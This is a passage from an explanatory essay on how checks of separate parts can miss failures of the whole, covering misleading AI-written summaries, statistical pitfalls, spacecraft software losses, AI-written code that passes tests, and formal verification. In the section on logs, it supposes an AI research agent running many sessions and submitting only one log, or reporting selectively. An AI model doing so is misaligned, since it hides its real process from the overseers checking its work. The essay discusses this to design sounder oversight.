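*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested a harder case, in which all the facts are about the right people. In its opening example, Mike was violent towards Amy, she left him, and she later went out with another man. If a text puts the outing first, readers will think the outing provoked the violence. The paper calls such texts montage lies, after the film editors' term for arranging scenes.

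The 1,303 test cases come from summaries of books and television episodes. A language model listed the events in each summary, a program shuffled them, and the model then wrote a smooth text that presented each event as following the one before. The degree of shuffling is the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order. If four events appear in the order 3, 1, 2, 4, two of the six pairs are wrong (3 before 1, and 3 before 2), so the degree is 33%. Each summary had four false versions, with degrees of shuffling from 80–90% down to 5–15%. False versions with less shuffling are harder to notice.

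An evaluator should give the true summary a higher score than the false one. The table shows how often it would do so for a true text and a false text chosen at random, averaged over the four levels. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Evaluator | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Separate atomic facts | 50.5% |
| AlignScore | Separate sentences | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | The whole text at once | 64.2% |
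| DoveScore | Separate facts and the order of events | 65.3% |

FActScore and DoveScore also used GPT-4o mini, a small model. A stronger model would probably improve the last two results, but it could not fix FActScore, because even a perfect fact-checker would give both versions full marks. DoveScore, Zheng and colleagues' own method, multiplies the share of correct events by the share of event pairs in the right order. It then averages the result with the share of correct descriptive facts, weighted by the number of facts of each kind. At the lowest level of shuffling, DoveScore was right only 57.9% of the time.

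Its weakness seems to be working out the order of events, because the order is easy to check once somebody has written it down. If each event happened after the one before it, the whole sequence is in order, so 20 events need only 19 comparisons. As with the numbered path, local checks can establish a relation between distant parts when the author supplies the right labels, here dates.

Causal claims are harder to check. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because no mountain in Japan is higher than Mount Fuji. Both facts are true, but the height of Mount Fuji obviously doesn't explain Tokyo's population. A checker could treat the causal link as a third claim and reject it. But if the writer drops the "because" and puts the two facts side by side, the text contains no third claim, and readers may disagree about whether the writer implied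 one.

Later methods keep more of the context with each fact. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a French population of 64.5 million "as of 2026" and "excluding overseas departments". Splitting can separate the number from these conditions, and without them it may be wrong. The paper's method attaches the conditions to the fact and checks each condition separately. Across five language models, its scores for 157 biographies were closer on average to human scores than those of two earlier methods. The method handles context within a single fact, but it doesn't check what several facts suggest together. Such work also lacks a general standard. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 works relevant to formal methods in fact-checking and found none that formally specifies how to write a claim in checkable form.

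### Facts that are missing

A text can also mislead by omission. *Beware of deception* (2023) mentions the claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for India's electronic census. The claim leaves out that the government would supply them, and checking the sentence alone would not reveal the omission. *RCMN* (2026) found a similar limit in AI models tested on public messages. The models could often tell how readers would interpret a message, but were much less reliable at explaining how it misled, particularly when the explanation depended on omitted information or outside evidence.

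FActScore measures *precision*, the share of a text's claims that are true. As Liu and colleagues point out, this favours short answers, since a writer can raise the score by making fewer claims. Measuring omission requires *recall*, the share of required claims that the text includes, so somebody must first determine which claims are required.

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by using Cochrane reviews, in which experts survey the studies on a medical question and write a conclusion. They asked AI systems the same questions and, in the main test, blocked access to the reviews. The eight models and research agents in that test missed between 55.4% and 84.7% of the facts in the experts' conclusions. OpenEvidence, a medical AI service tested separately with access to the reviews, still missed about 48%. Newer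 models do better but still leave out a lot. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 on a measure that combines precision and recall, and no model exceeded 0.49 for either. Of the 20 logs that Jung and colleagues examined in detail, 18 showed failures in combining the evidence, such as overstating the certainty of weak findings, and 6 showed failures in finding or choosing sources.

These figures overstate the share of answers that mislead, because not every missing fact would change a patient's decision. The method also works only because experts have already reviewed the evidence. Someone who asks an AI system a new question has no expert conclusion to compare with the answer.

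Facts can also disappear while AI agents work together. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divided the facts about a moral dilemma or news story among several agents and had them discuss it for three rounds. A language model had labelled facts as critical if omitting them could change a reader's judgement. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents lost more than half of the critical facts, and up to 72% in the worst setting. Groups of Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 agents lost 22% to 38%. Human annotators agreed with the labels only about 77% of the time, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a reader who received only the final consensus could not tell which facts the agents had started with.

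### Correct percentages that point both ways

In data analysis, every number can be right and the conclusion wrong. Suppose an AI system compares two treatments using hospital records.

| Patients who recovered | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All patients | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

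Treatment A does better than B for both mild and severe cases, yet B does better overall. This reversal, called *Simpson's paradox*, arises here because most of A's patients were severe cases, who recover less often under either treatment. If each treatment had been given to equal numbers of mild and severe cases, 70% of patients would have recovered on A and 60% on B.

Whether to compare patients within groups or in total depends on how the groups arose. If doctors gave A to sicker patients, severity affected both the choice of treatment and the chance of recovery, so the analyst should compare patients of similar severity. But suppose the patients were equally ill at the start, and the table records severity a week after treatment began. B may then work by turning severe cases into mild ones. Comparing within groups would hide this benefit, so it would be better to compare the totals.

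The same six percentages therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on facts that are not in the table. A checker who recalculates all six will find no mistake in either report. Even a checker who knows when doctors assessed severity may miss another, unrecorded difference between the patients. Assigning treatments at random protects against this, because the two groups then differ only by chance, even in ways nobody measured.

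### Twenty honest tests

A statistical test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. Suppose an AI agent tests 20 foods for a link to a disease, and none has one. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false positives is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one is 64%. With 100 foods, it is 99.4%.

If the agent finds a link with one food and writes a paper about that food, the data are real and the calculation is correct. A referee who repeats the analysis will get the same result. The problem is which analyses the agent ran and which it reported. If it had planned only that one test, it could have produced an identical paper, and the finding would have been better evidence. No check of the paper alone can distinguish these two histories, just as no check at a single node could distinguish the ring from a path.

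A reader who knows how many tests were run can easily correct for them. If the agent requires each of 20 tests to be significant at the 0.25% level, the chance of any false positive is at most 5%, however the tests are related. This *Bonferroni correction* makes real effects harder to detect, so researchers who test thousands of hypotheses often accept some false positives and try to limit their share of the reported findings instead. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true and the tests detect 80% of the true ones. At the 5% level, the results will include about 80 real effects and 45 false positives, so about 36% of the reported findings will be wrong.

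Counting the tests is not always enough. An analyst may run only one test but choose it after looking at the data, and would have chosen another had the data been different. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths. The analyst can truthfully report running a single test, but the false-positive rate can still be far above 5%.

### Believing every claim but not the whole book

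In 1965, the philosopher David Makinson described the *preface paradox*, a puzzle about combining the evidence for separate claims. An author has checked every claim in a long book and believes each one. In the preface, the author still apologises for the errors that must remain, because earlier books of the same kind all had some. The author therefore also believes that at least one of the claims is false. These beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems justified.

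One reply, which Henry Kyburg defended, is to give up the rule that anyone who is justified in believing two claims is also justified in believing both together. This is natural if "justified" means something like "at least 95% probable", because two independent claims that are each 96% probable are only about 92% probable together. Without the rule, a valid argument from justified premises no longer guarantees a justified conclusion. But this is less of a problem in short arguments, since ten premises that are each 99.9% probable still make the conclusion at least 99% probable.

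Richard Jeffrey preferred to replace outright belief with degrees of confidence. On this view, an author can be 99% confident of each claim in a book and, without contradiction, almost certain that the book contains an error. Critics object that people do assert things outright and have to decide which sentences to put in a book. Hannes Leitgeb proposed in 2014 that publishing a book commits its author only to the vast majority of its claims being true. That standard suits an encyclopedia better than a proof, where one false lemma can invalidate the result.

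One can also keep the rule and reject the preface, on the grounds that the author has no evidence against any particular claim. This is the least convincing reply, because errors in earlier books are good evidence that this one has errors too.

The first three replies differ over the words "belief" and "justified", but all allow an author to be confident of each claim and still doubt that the book is free of errors. Someone who has checked an AI system's report claim by claim can therefore often certify that nearly all the claims are right, but much less often that all of them are. Certifying nearly all of them is enough if the argument for the conclusion is stable, meaning it can still hold when a few claims are false, but not if it is conjunctive, meaning it depends on every claim being true.

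### More context, or a record of the process

Better local checks could catch several of these failures. A checker could require the author to explain why each list of cases is complete and to include with each lemma the definitions it uses. "Dick Hanley died in 1970" becomes false once the author specifies which Dick Hanley is meant. In each case, the author adds information that the part lacked, so the check can stay small.

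Selective reporting is different because the evidence is not in the finished work. *Preregistration* creates that evidence by having researchers deposit a dated plan before they see the data. The plan states their hypotheses, how much data they will collect, which cases they will exclude and which tests they will run. A reader can then check whether every planned test appears in the paper and whether every reported test was in the plan. Like the commitment in a succinct proof, the plan fixes the choices before their results are known.

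In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration was not yet standard, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 did. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but it probably explains some of it.

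A plan has to be specific to be useful. For example, "We will examine diet and health" permits all 20 food tests. Researchers can also file a plan after looking at the data, or file several and cite the one that fits their results. A plan also cannot fix a bad design. If the plan is to compare total recovery rates in the hospital records, the analyst can follow it exactly and still recommend the worse treatment.

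A complete log of an AI research agent's work could reveal more than a plan would. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, classify errors using full records of what agents searched for, opened and wrote. Their categories include stopping a search too early and ignoring a source that contradicts the others. Both errors may leave no sign in the final report, but a log can show that the agent opened the contradictory source. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that current research agents leave no trace that would let a reader reconstruct how the evidence supports each claim. A list of citations isn't enough for this, because agents often cite sources on the right topic that don't support the sentence.

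A log is also long, and somebody has to check it. Some checks are simple enough for a program, which can count the statistical tests in the log and compare the total with the number in the report. But the count is useful only if the log is complete, and an agent could run 20 separate sessions and submit the log of only one. The log should therefore come from a system that the agent doesn't control, such as the server that holds the data, which can record every query.

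## Engineering: components that pass and systems that fail

A reader can only inspect a research report, but an engineer can run each part of a machine or program and see whether it works. Parts that pass their tests can still make a system that fails, usually for one of four reasons:

- Two parts make different assumptions about what passes between them. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because one team supplied thruster data in English units and another team read them as metric.
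- Two parts interact badly. Suppose a cleaning program deletes every file that nobody has opened for 30 days, and a backup program opens every file each night. Both work as designed, but the cleaning program never deletes anything and the disk fills up.
- Two parts share a resource. Two programs that each need 5 gigabytes of memory both run on an 8-gigabyte machine, but not at the same time.
- Nobody is responsible for a requirement. If a website must answer within a second and five teams each build one stage, every team can pass its own tests while the total takes too long.

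### The Mars Polar Lander

The Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and NASA never heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory managed the mission, and its review board concluded in *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the software had probably shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. The lander was not designed to send data during its descent, so the board could not rule out other causes, but it had little doubt about this one.

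The lander had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to stop them. The legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres, and the movement usually produced a brief false signal. JPL describes what the software would then have done:

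1. About 12 minutes before the lander reached a height of 40 metres, the software started the routine that read each sensor 100 times a second.
2. If a sensor showed contact twice in a row, the software recorded a touchdown for that leg. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always had this effect.
3. At 40 metres, the software looked for broken sensors and excluded any that were showing contact at that moment. The false signal had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensor passed.
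4. The software then enabled engine shutdown, found the recorded touchdown and stopped the engines. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

One extra line of code prevents this by clearing the record at each new reading. Engineers added it to the software for the next lander.

The software met its written specification. It had to read the sensors 100 times a second, exclude any sensor that showed contact twice when shutdown became possible, and declare a landing when any good sensor had shown contact twice. The specification did not require those last two readings to come from below 40 metres. The requirements for the whole lander barred the software from using the sensor data above a certain height, at first 12 metres and later 40, but the software specification omitted this rule. The testers worked from the same specification, so they never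 tested for it.

Even the full requirement did not mention false signals, although they were one of the reasons for it. The lander's designers also had a sensible reason to read the sensors from the start. Sudden changes in processor load had caused trouble on other missions, and the early readings kept the load constant.

The engineers had several chances to find the fault. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals. Two weeks later, the software team reviewed the touchdown code, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. In June 1998, a team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a wiring error blocked the sensor signals. The team corrected the wiring and checked that pushing on the feet registered as a touchdown, but did not unfold the legs again. After the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, more than 50 senior JPL experts reviewed how the landing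 might fail. They identified a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause, but the description of the software and its tests by Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, left the reviewers with no concerns.

An engineer found the fault by accident while testing the next lander. He pressed a button that simulated touchdown too early and let go, and the engines later shut down prematurely. Engineers then unfolded that lander's legs twice in a chamber that imitated conditions on Mars. The tests produced six false signals. Three of them would have stopped the engines, including at least one in each test.

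### Does safety belong to the system?

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has used this accident as an example, argues that safety is a property of a system, not of its components. A component is reliable if it meets its specification, and a system is safe if it does no harm. Reliable components can still cause an accident through the way they interact, and a system can remain safe when a component fails if the failure is harmless.

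The lander supports her distinction. Its software would have behaved the same way on every flight, so making it more reliable would not have helped. Extra sensors made things worse because any one of them could stop the engines. Each added sensor made a missed touchdown less likely but a false one more likely. If each leg has an even chance of producing a false signal that counts, as in the chamber tests, and the legs are independent, the chance that at least one of three does so is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Six signals are too few for a good estimate, but the risk of a false touchdown clearly rises with each sensor added.

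JPL concluded that a unit test, which tests one piece of software by itself, would have caught the fault if protection against false signals had been a software requirement. This contradicts the stronger claim that checking components cannot make a system safe. Checks of the whole system were not reliable either, since the 1998 test of the legs and the software together missed the fault, and so did the 50 experts. Leveson is right that somebody had to consider the legs and the software together to work out what the software needed to do, but after that a local test would have been enough to catch the fault.

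Whether better tests of a component could have prevented a failure depends on whether the same component, unchanged, would have worked in another system. The lander's software would have worked on a spacecraft whose legs gave no false signals, so a tester who knows nothing about the legs cannot tell whether the software is right or wrong. Similarly, a local check at a node on the ring cannot rule out that the node is on a path. But a function that returns the wrong square root is wrong in any system, and a better test of that function alone will find the error.

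### Contracts between components

The missing information can take the form of a contract. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, each component promises a result provided that its surroundings keep certain promises in return. The notation ⟨P⟩ A ⟨Q⟩ means that if P holds, component A guarantees Q. The basic rule is:

If ⟨P⟩ A ⟨Q⟩ and ⟨Q⟩ B ⟨R⟩, then A and B together guarantee R whenever P holds.

For the lander, A is the legs with their sensors and B is the software:

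- P: the legs finish unfolding well above 40 metres.
- Q: no sensor gives a false signal at or below 40 metres.
- R: the software does not stop the engines before touchdown.

The leg team can check its contract by measuring how long the false signals last, which is a few hundredths of a second. The software team can check its own by testing the software with every pattern of signals that Q allows, including false ones above 40 metres. The real software would have failed that check because it met R only under a stronger assumption, Q′, that no false signals would occur at any time after it started reading the sensors. The leg team could guarantee Q but not Q′, and a reviewer could have noticed this by comparing the two statements, without reading any code.

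*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, shows how an unwritten assumption can destroy a rocket. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. ESA's summary of the findings, *Ariane 501* (1996), reports that both of the inertial reference systems, which track the rocket's position and movement, failed simultaneously. Their software came from Ariane 4 and converted a number that depended on horizontal speed into a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. The number stayed small enough on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster and the conversion failed. The backup system failed too because it ran the same software.

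Contracts also work for shared resources. If each of the two programs on the 8-gigabyte machine has a contract limiting it to 4 gigabytes, testers can check them separately. But contracts cover only the interactions that somebody has written down, and real machines have many others, such as heat and vibration.

### When promises go round in a circle

Components often depend on each other. Suppose two programs take turns sending messages, and each guarantees that its next message will have at most 1,000 characters, provided every message it has received was within that limit. If both guarantees hold, no message is ever too long. As with the lines of a formal proof, there can be no first failure, because each guarantee depends only on earlier messages.

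This argument fails if the promises concern the same moment. Suppose program A always keeps x equal to y, and program B always keeps y equal to x. A can promise that x is 0 if y is 0, and B can promise that y is 0 if x is 0. These promises don't guarantee that both values are 0. If both were 1, neither program would have broken its promise, because neither assumption would be true. Both values are guaranteed to stay 0 if they start at 0 and each program copies the other's previous value.

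Promises that something will eventually happen can also be circular. If A promises to write to B after hearing from B, and B promises to write to A after hearing from A, both can keep their promises by staying silent forever.

JPL found a fault of this kind in the Mars Polar Lander while investigating its loss. The lander had a backup receiver, and the software was supposed to switch to it after a set time without commands from Earth. After landing, however, the timer could start only once a command had arrived. If the main receiver had failed during the descent, no command would have arrived, so the timer would never have started and the software would never have switched to the backup.

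A second error would have kept the timer from reaching its limit even without the first. The limit was 24 hours, and the software restarted the count whenever the lander woke from sleep, but the lander was never going to stay awake that long. Neither setting was necessarily wrong by itself. In some cases, a separate program would still have rescued the lander by switching receivers at a fixed time, a few days after landing. The program avoided the circle because it depended on the clock and needed no command.

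### Leaks that no single run reveals

A complete record of a flight would show an early engine shutdown, but a complete record of one run of a program may not show whether the program leaks a secret. Suppose a program receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and prints a bit. In one run the secret is 1 and the program prints 1. It may have printed the secret, or it may print 1 every time. To find out, a tester has to compare this run with one in which the secret is 0.

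In 2008, Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named requirements of this kind *hyperproperties*. An ordinary property is a condition that each run meets or fails by itself, and a program has the property if every run meets it. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of runs. For a program that makes no random choices, the requirement not to leak is:

Any two runs with the same public input have the same public output, whatever their secrets are.

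A verifier can turn this into an ordinary property by treating two copies of the program as a single larger program. The copies receive the same public input but different secrets, and the verifier has to prove that their outputs match. It can do this with the usual methods, including loop invariants that relate the two copies. Testing is weaker because a program might give a different output for only one secret in a million, and random pairs of runs would almost always miss the difference.

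Two components can also jointly leak a secret that neither leaks alone. Let s be the secret bit and r a random bit that both components know. The first component publishes r and the second publishes s + r, where 1 + 1 = 0, as in the linearity test. Each published bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever s is, so running either component alone any number of times would reveal nothing about s. But anyone who sees both bits can add them to get s + r + r = s.

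The second component would be safe in a system that kept r private, so the weakness is not in either component's tests. A contract can require that r stay private, and a reviewer can then see that the first component violates that requirement.

### AI-written changes that pass the tests

For AI-written code, the usual local check is a set of automated tests. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects and uses tests to decide whether a model's code change solves each one. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines whether changes that pass would satisfy the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between 2024 and 2025, along with 47 changes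 that people had written and the projects had accepted. The maintainers did not know which changes came from people.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' test scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates.

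The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change: it did not properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could catch most failures of the first two kinds, though catching broken code elsewhere requires testing more than the changed part. Tests of the code's behavior cannot catch the third kind, because badly written code can behave correctly.

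The study probably underestimates what AI agents can do in practice. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* also explains that project tests sometimes reject good solutions because the tests were written to validate one specific change. This seems to have mattered little here, since METR found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of the 27 problems it checked.

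Newer models still have trouble meeting maintainers' standards. For *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 projects wrote down what they would require before accepting a change. A change that misses any essential requirement scores zero. The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Lu and colleagues work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent, and they chose the tasks to be difficult. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* lists four leading models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tied at 34.7% on Senior SWE-bench, which requires code to be both correct and tasteful.

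In one FrontierCode task, the agent had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a program. For warnings of several lines, Opus 4.8 printed the first line through the new function and sent the rest directly to the error stream. The maintainers wanted the whole warning to go through the function. Both versions print the same text, so no test of the program's current output can distinguish them. But if somebody later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each will go there. The agent's code works as intended only if the function always uses the error stream, which nobody had guaranteed. A reader could find the problem in the code, but only by considering how the function might change.

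### Extending the same program

Such assumptions matter more when agents keep building on their own code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight rounds. In each round the agent received new requirements and its own code from the previous round, but no record of its earlier reasoning. Hidden tests checked only what the program did, so the agent could design the code as it liked.

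None of the 15 models solved all the rounds of any problem. The table shows the best result among them, from GPT-5.5, and newer results from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*. *Erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that lies in overly complicated functions, and *verbosity* is the share of its lines that are duplicated or wasteful.

| Code written by | Rounds passing all the new tests | Rounds passing all new and earlier tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
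|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.1% | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27.6% | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29.6% | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.6% | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| People (473 Python projects) | not tested | not tested | 0.34 | 0.19 |

About half of the rounds that passed every test for the new requirements failed at least one test from an earlier round. Either the new change had broken something that used to work, or an old fault was still there. A reviewer who ran only the new tests would have approved a faulty program. Rerunning all the earlier tests would have caught these faults, so missing them would be the result of weak checks.

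Code quality also declined. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight rounds as the model kept adding nearly identical branches. A reviewer might reasonably accept each addition and still object to the final function.

Erosion rose in 53% of the human projects' histories, less often than in the agents' code. It also rose about a fifth as fast per step, but this comparison is unfair to the agents. Each of their steps adds a whole set of features, while a step in a human project is a single saved change that may affect only a few lines.

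It is less clear how much the messy code matters. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid common kinds of bad code, its erosion score fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of rounds that passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Messy code therefore does not seem to be the main reason for the failed tests. The harm may appear only after more than eight rounds, when the complicated functions become hard to change safely. The instructions also did little to slow the decline from one round to the next.

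### Reviewing with the whole program in view

If a change can be wrong because of code elsewhere, a reviewer should be able to see that code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. Many earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. The team gave GPT-5 access to each project's whole repository and let it run code, and human evaluators judged its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. The model found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than it did without this access, and special training improved it further. It gained repository access and the ability to run code together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

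OpenAI now uses such a reviewer on all its internal code changes, and by October 2025 the reviewer was also checking more than 100,000 outside changes a day. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's cloud coding agent. Authors altered their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. These figures suggest that the reviewer finds real problems, but they don't measure how many it misses. Because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may miss the kinds of mistakes the model tends to make. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

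Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that a reviewer who has the whole repository still lacks the developers' intentions and often the full environment in which the code will run. This would have seriously limited a review of the Mars Polar Lander's software. A reviewer with all the code could have seen that it kept an old touchdown signal, but the evidence that the legs would produce a false signal was in the results of a mechanical test.

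## Moving AI output into checkable form

The reviewers of the lander's software needed a written promise about what the leg sensors could do. People can ask an AI system to supply this kind of evidence with its work, in a form that can be verified with small checks. The traditional objection is that producing such evidence takes too much work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls, took about 20 work-years according to Hales, who first proved the theorem on paper. The formal proof has about 500,000 lines, or 25,000 per work-year.

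The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days in August 2026. Anthropic reports that the agents wrote about six billion tokens, or some 460 per line of the finished proof. Line counts exaggerate the difference from the Kepler project, because AI systems write long proofs. People cut one AI-written proof, about packing balls in 24 dimensions, from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. But the difference in time is real, and smaller projects no longer need a laboratory's budget. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise, in three days, Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

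The first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that stores a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent can take one statement and prove it from others without reading their proofs. This is safe because valid formal proofs combine into a valid proof of the whole, even if each agent understands little of the rest.

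The project also had advantages that most AI work lacks. The agents followed a published simplification of Andrew Wiles's proof, which experts had studied for decades, and Mathlib already contained the statement. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about formalisation, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Still, cost is no longer the main obstacle for a theorem with an exact statement and a complete written proof, which most other work does not have.

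### Specifying a sorting function

Programs come closest to checkable form, because a person can write down exactly what a program must do. A person approves a specification, an AI system writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a machine checks the proof. In Dafny, a programming language built for such proofs, the specification consists of *preconditions*, which the input must satisfy, and *postconditions*, which the output must then satisfy.

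The obvious postcondition for a function that sorts a list of whole numbers is that the output is in order, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The table adds one requirement at a time.

| Postcondition | A wrong program that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | Return an empty list |
| It also has the same length as the input | Return a list of zeros of that length |
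| It also contains the same values as the input | Turn 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 2 |
| It also contains each value as often as the input does | None |

Only one list meets the last specification, because the smallest value must come first, as many times as it occurs in the input, then the next smallest, and so on. Any program that meets the specification therefore returns the right answer, whatever method it uses.

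Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, turn this into a test. They call a specification *strong* if it permits exactly one output for every permitted input, and *weak* if some input has more than one. Both verdicts can come with a certificate:

- To show that a specification is weak, the prover supplies a second program that also satisfies it and an input on which the two programs give different outputs.
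- To show that it is strong, the prover calls the function twice on the same input and proves that the results match. Dafny uses only the specification when it reasons about a call, so this proof cannot depend on how the program works.

One example is a function that counts how many rungs must be added to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its specification requires only that the answer is not negative, so an alternative program that always returns 0 also satisfies it. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the original program returns 462. The benchmark containing this specification had labelled it strong.

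The label "strong" turned out to be unreliable for specifications. Silva and colleagues produced certificates for 3,910 functions from two benchmarks and found that 85% of the specifications were weak. In one benchmark's single-function files, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. They also cite a study of IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. Researchers switched off the code that removes duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification.

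A weak specification can be acceptable. If somebody asks for a shortest route and two are equally short, either will do. A strong specification can still be wrong, since "sorted from largest to smallest" is just as strong as "sorted from smallest to largest". The certificates show a person how much freedom a specification leaves and therefore where to look, but only the person knows whether that freedom matters.

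### How often AI systems succeed

*P³* (2026) compares verified programming benchmarks, which differ in how much they give the model. Some ask for a specification, a program and a proof, while others supply the specification and program and ask only for the proof. DafnyBench is one of the easier kind, because the model only has to add the hints Dafny needs to complete a proof. The best model in the original study solved about 68% of its problems. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best model in a 2025 re-test solved about 89%, and *AxDafny* (2026) raised this to 92.7%.

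VeriContest, published in May 2026, separately tests how well models write programs, specifications and proofs, using about a thousand competitive-programming problems in Rust. On the first attempt, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program for 92% of the problems, a correct specification for 48% and an accepted proof for 14%. It produced all three from a description in words for only 5%.

Within five months, the proofs were no longer the bottleneck. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated all 1,007 programs and their specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, for $1,792. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. A second run, in which the cheaper GPT-6 Luna tried each theorem first, cost about a third as much.

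Serbanuta and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the verifier, say that the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each proof, while their agents could run Lean without limit and submit up to 40 versions. So they also gave Opus 5.5 the benchmark's original task for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. Feedback from the checker therefore explains much of the improvement. The improvement still counts, because feedback on where a proof fails is one of the main attractions of formal work.

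Model progress matters too. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at medium effort or above, for about 50 cents per theorem.

These are small, self-contained problems, but similar methods work on software in use. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes proofs about production cryptographic code, and Google DeepMind has produced proofs about the code behind Signal.

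The VeriContest run began with specifications that experts had already reviewed, but Serbanuta and colleagues still had to check their translations of them. The benchmark's test cases confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translations. AI agents reviewed the rest, some individually and some by sampling, and found no errors. Results are much lower when the model has to write the specification itself, and the 48% for specifications is now a more serious limit than the 14% for proofs was.

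### What "verified" leaves out

A high verification rate can hide weak or missing specifications. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and ran it on HumanEval, a set of simple coding tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately stated specification. For most of the programs, Dafny had established that they were well formed and would terminate, but nothing general about their answers.

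This is because the system's instructions gave the model examples of correct outputs instead of a postcondition, and Dafny assumes such examples are true without proving them. Vempaty and colleagues also point out that the 1.9% is a measure of form. A postcondition can be useful without referring to a separate specification, but including those raises the share to only 5.3%.

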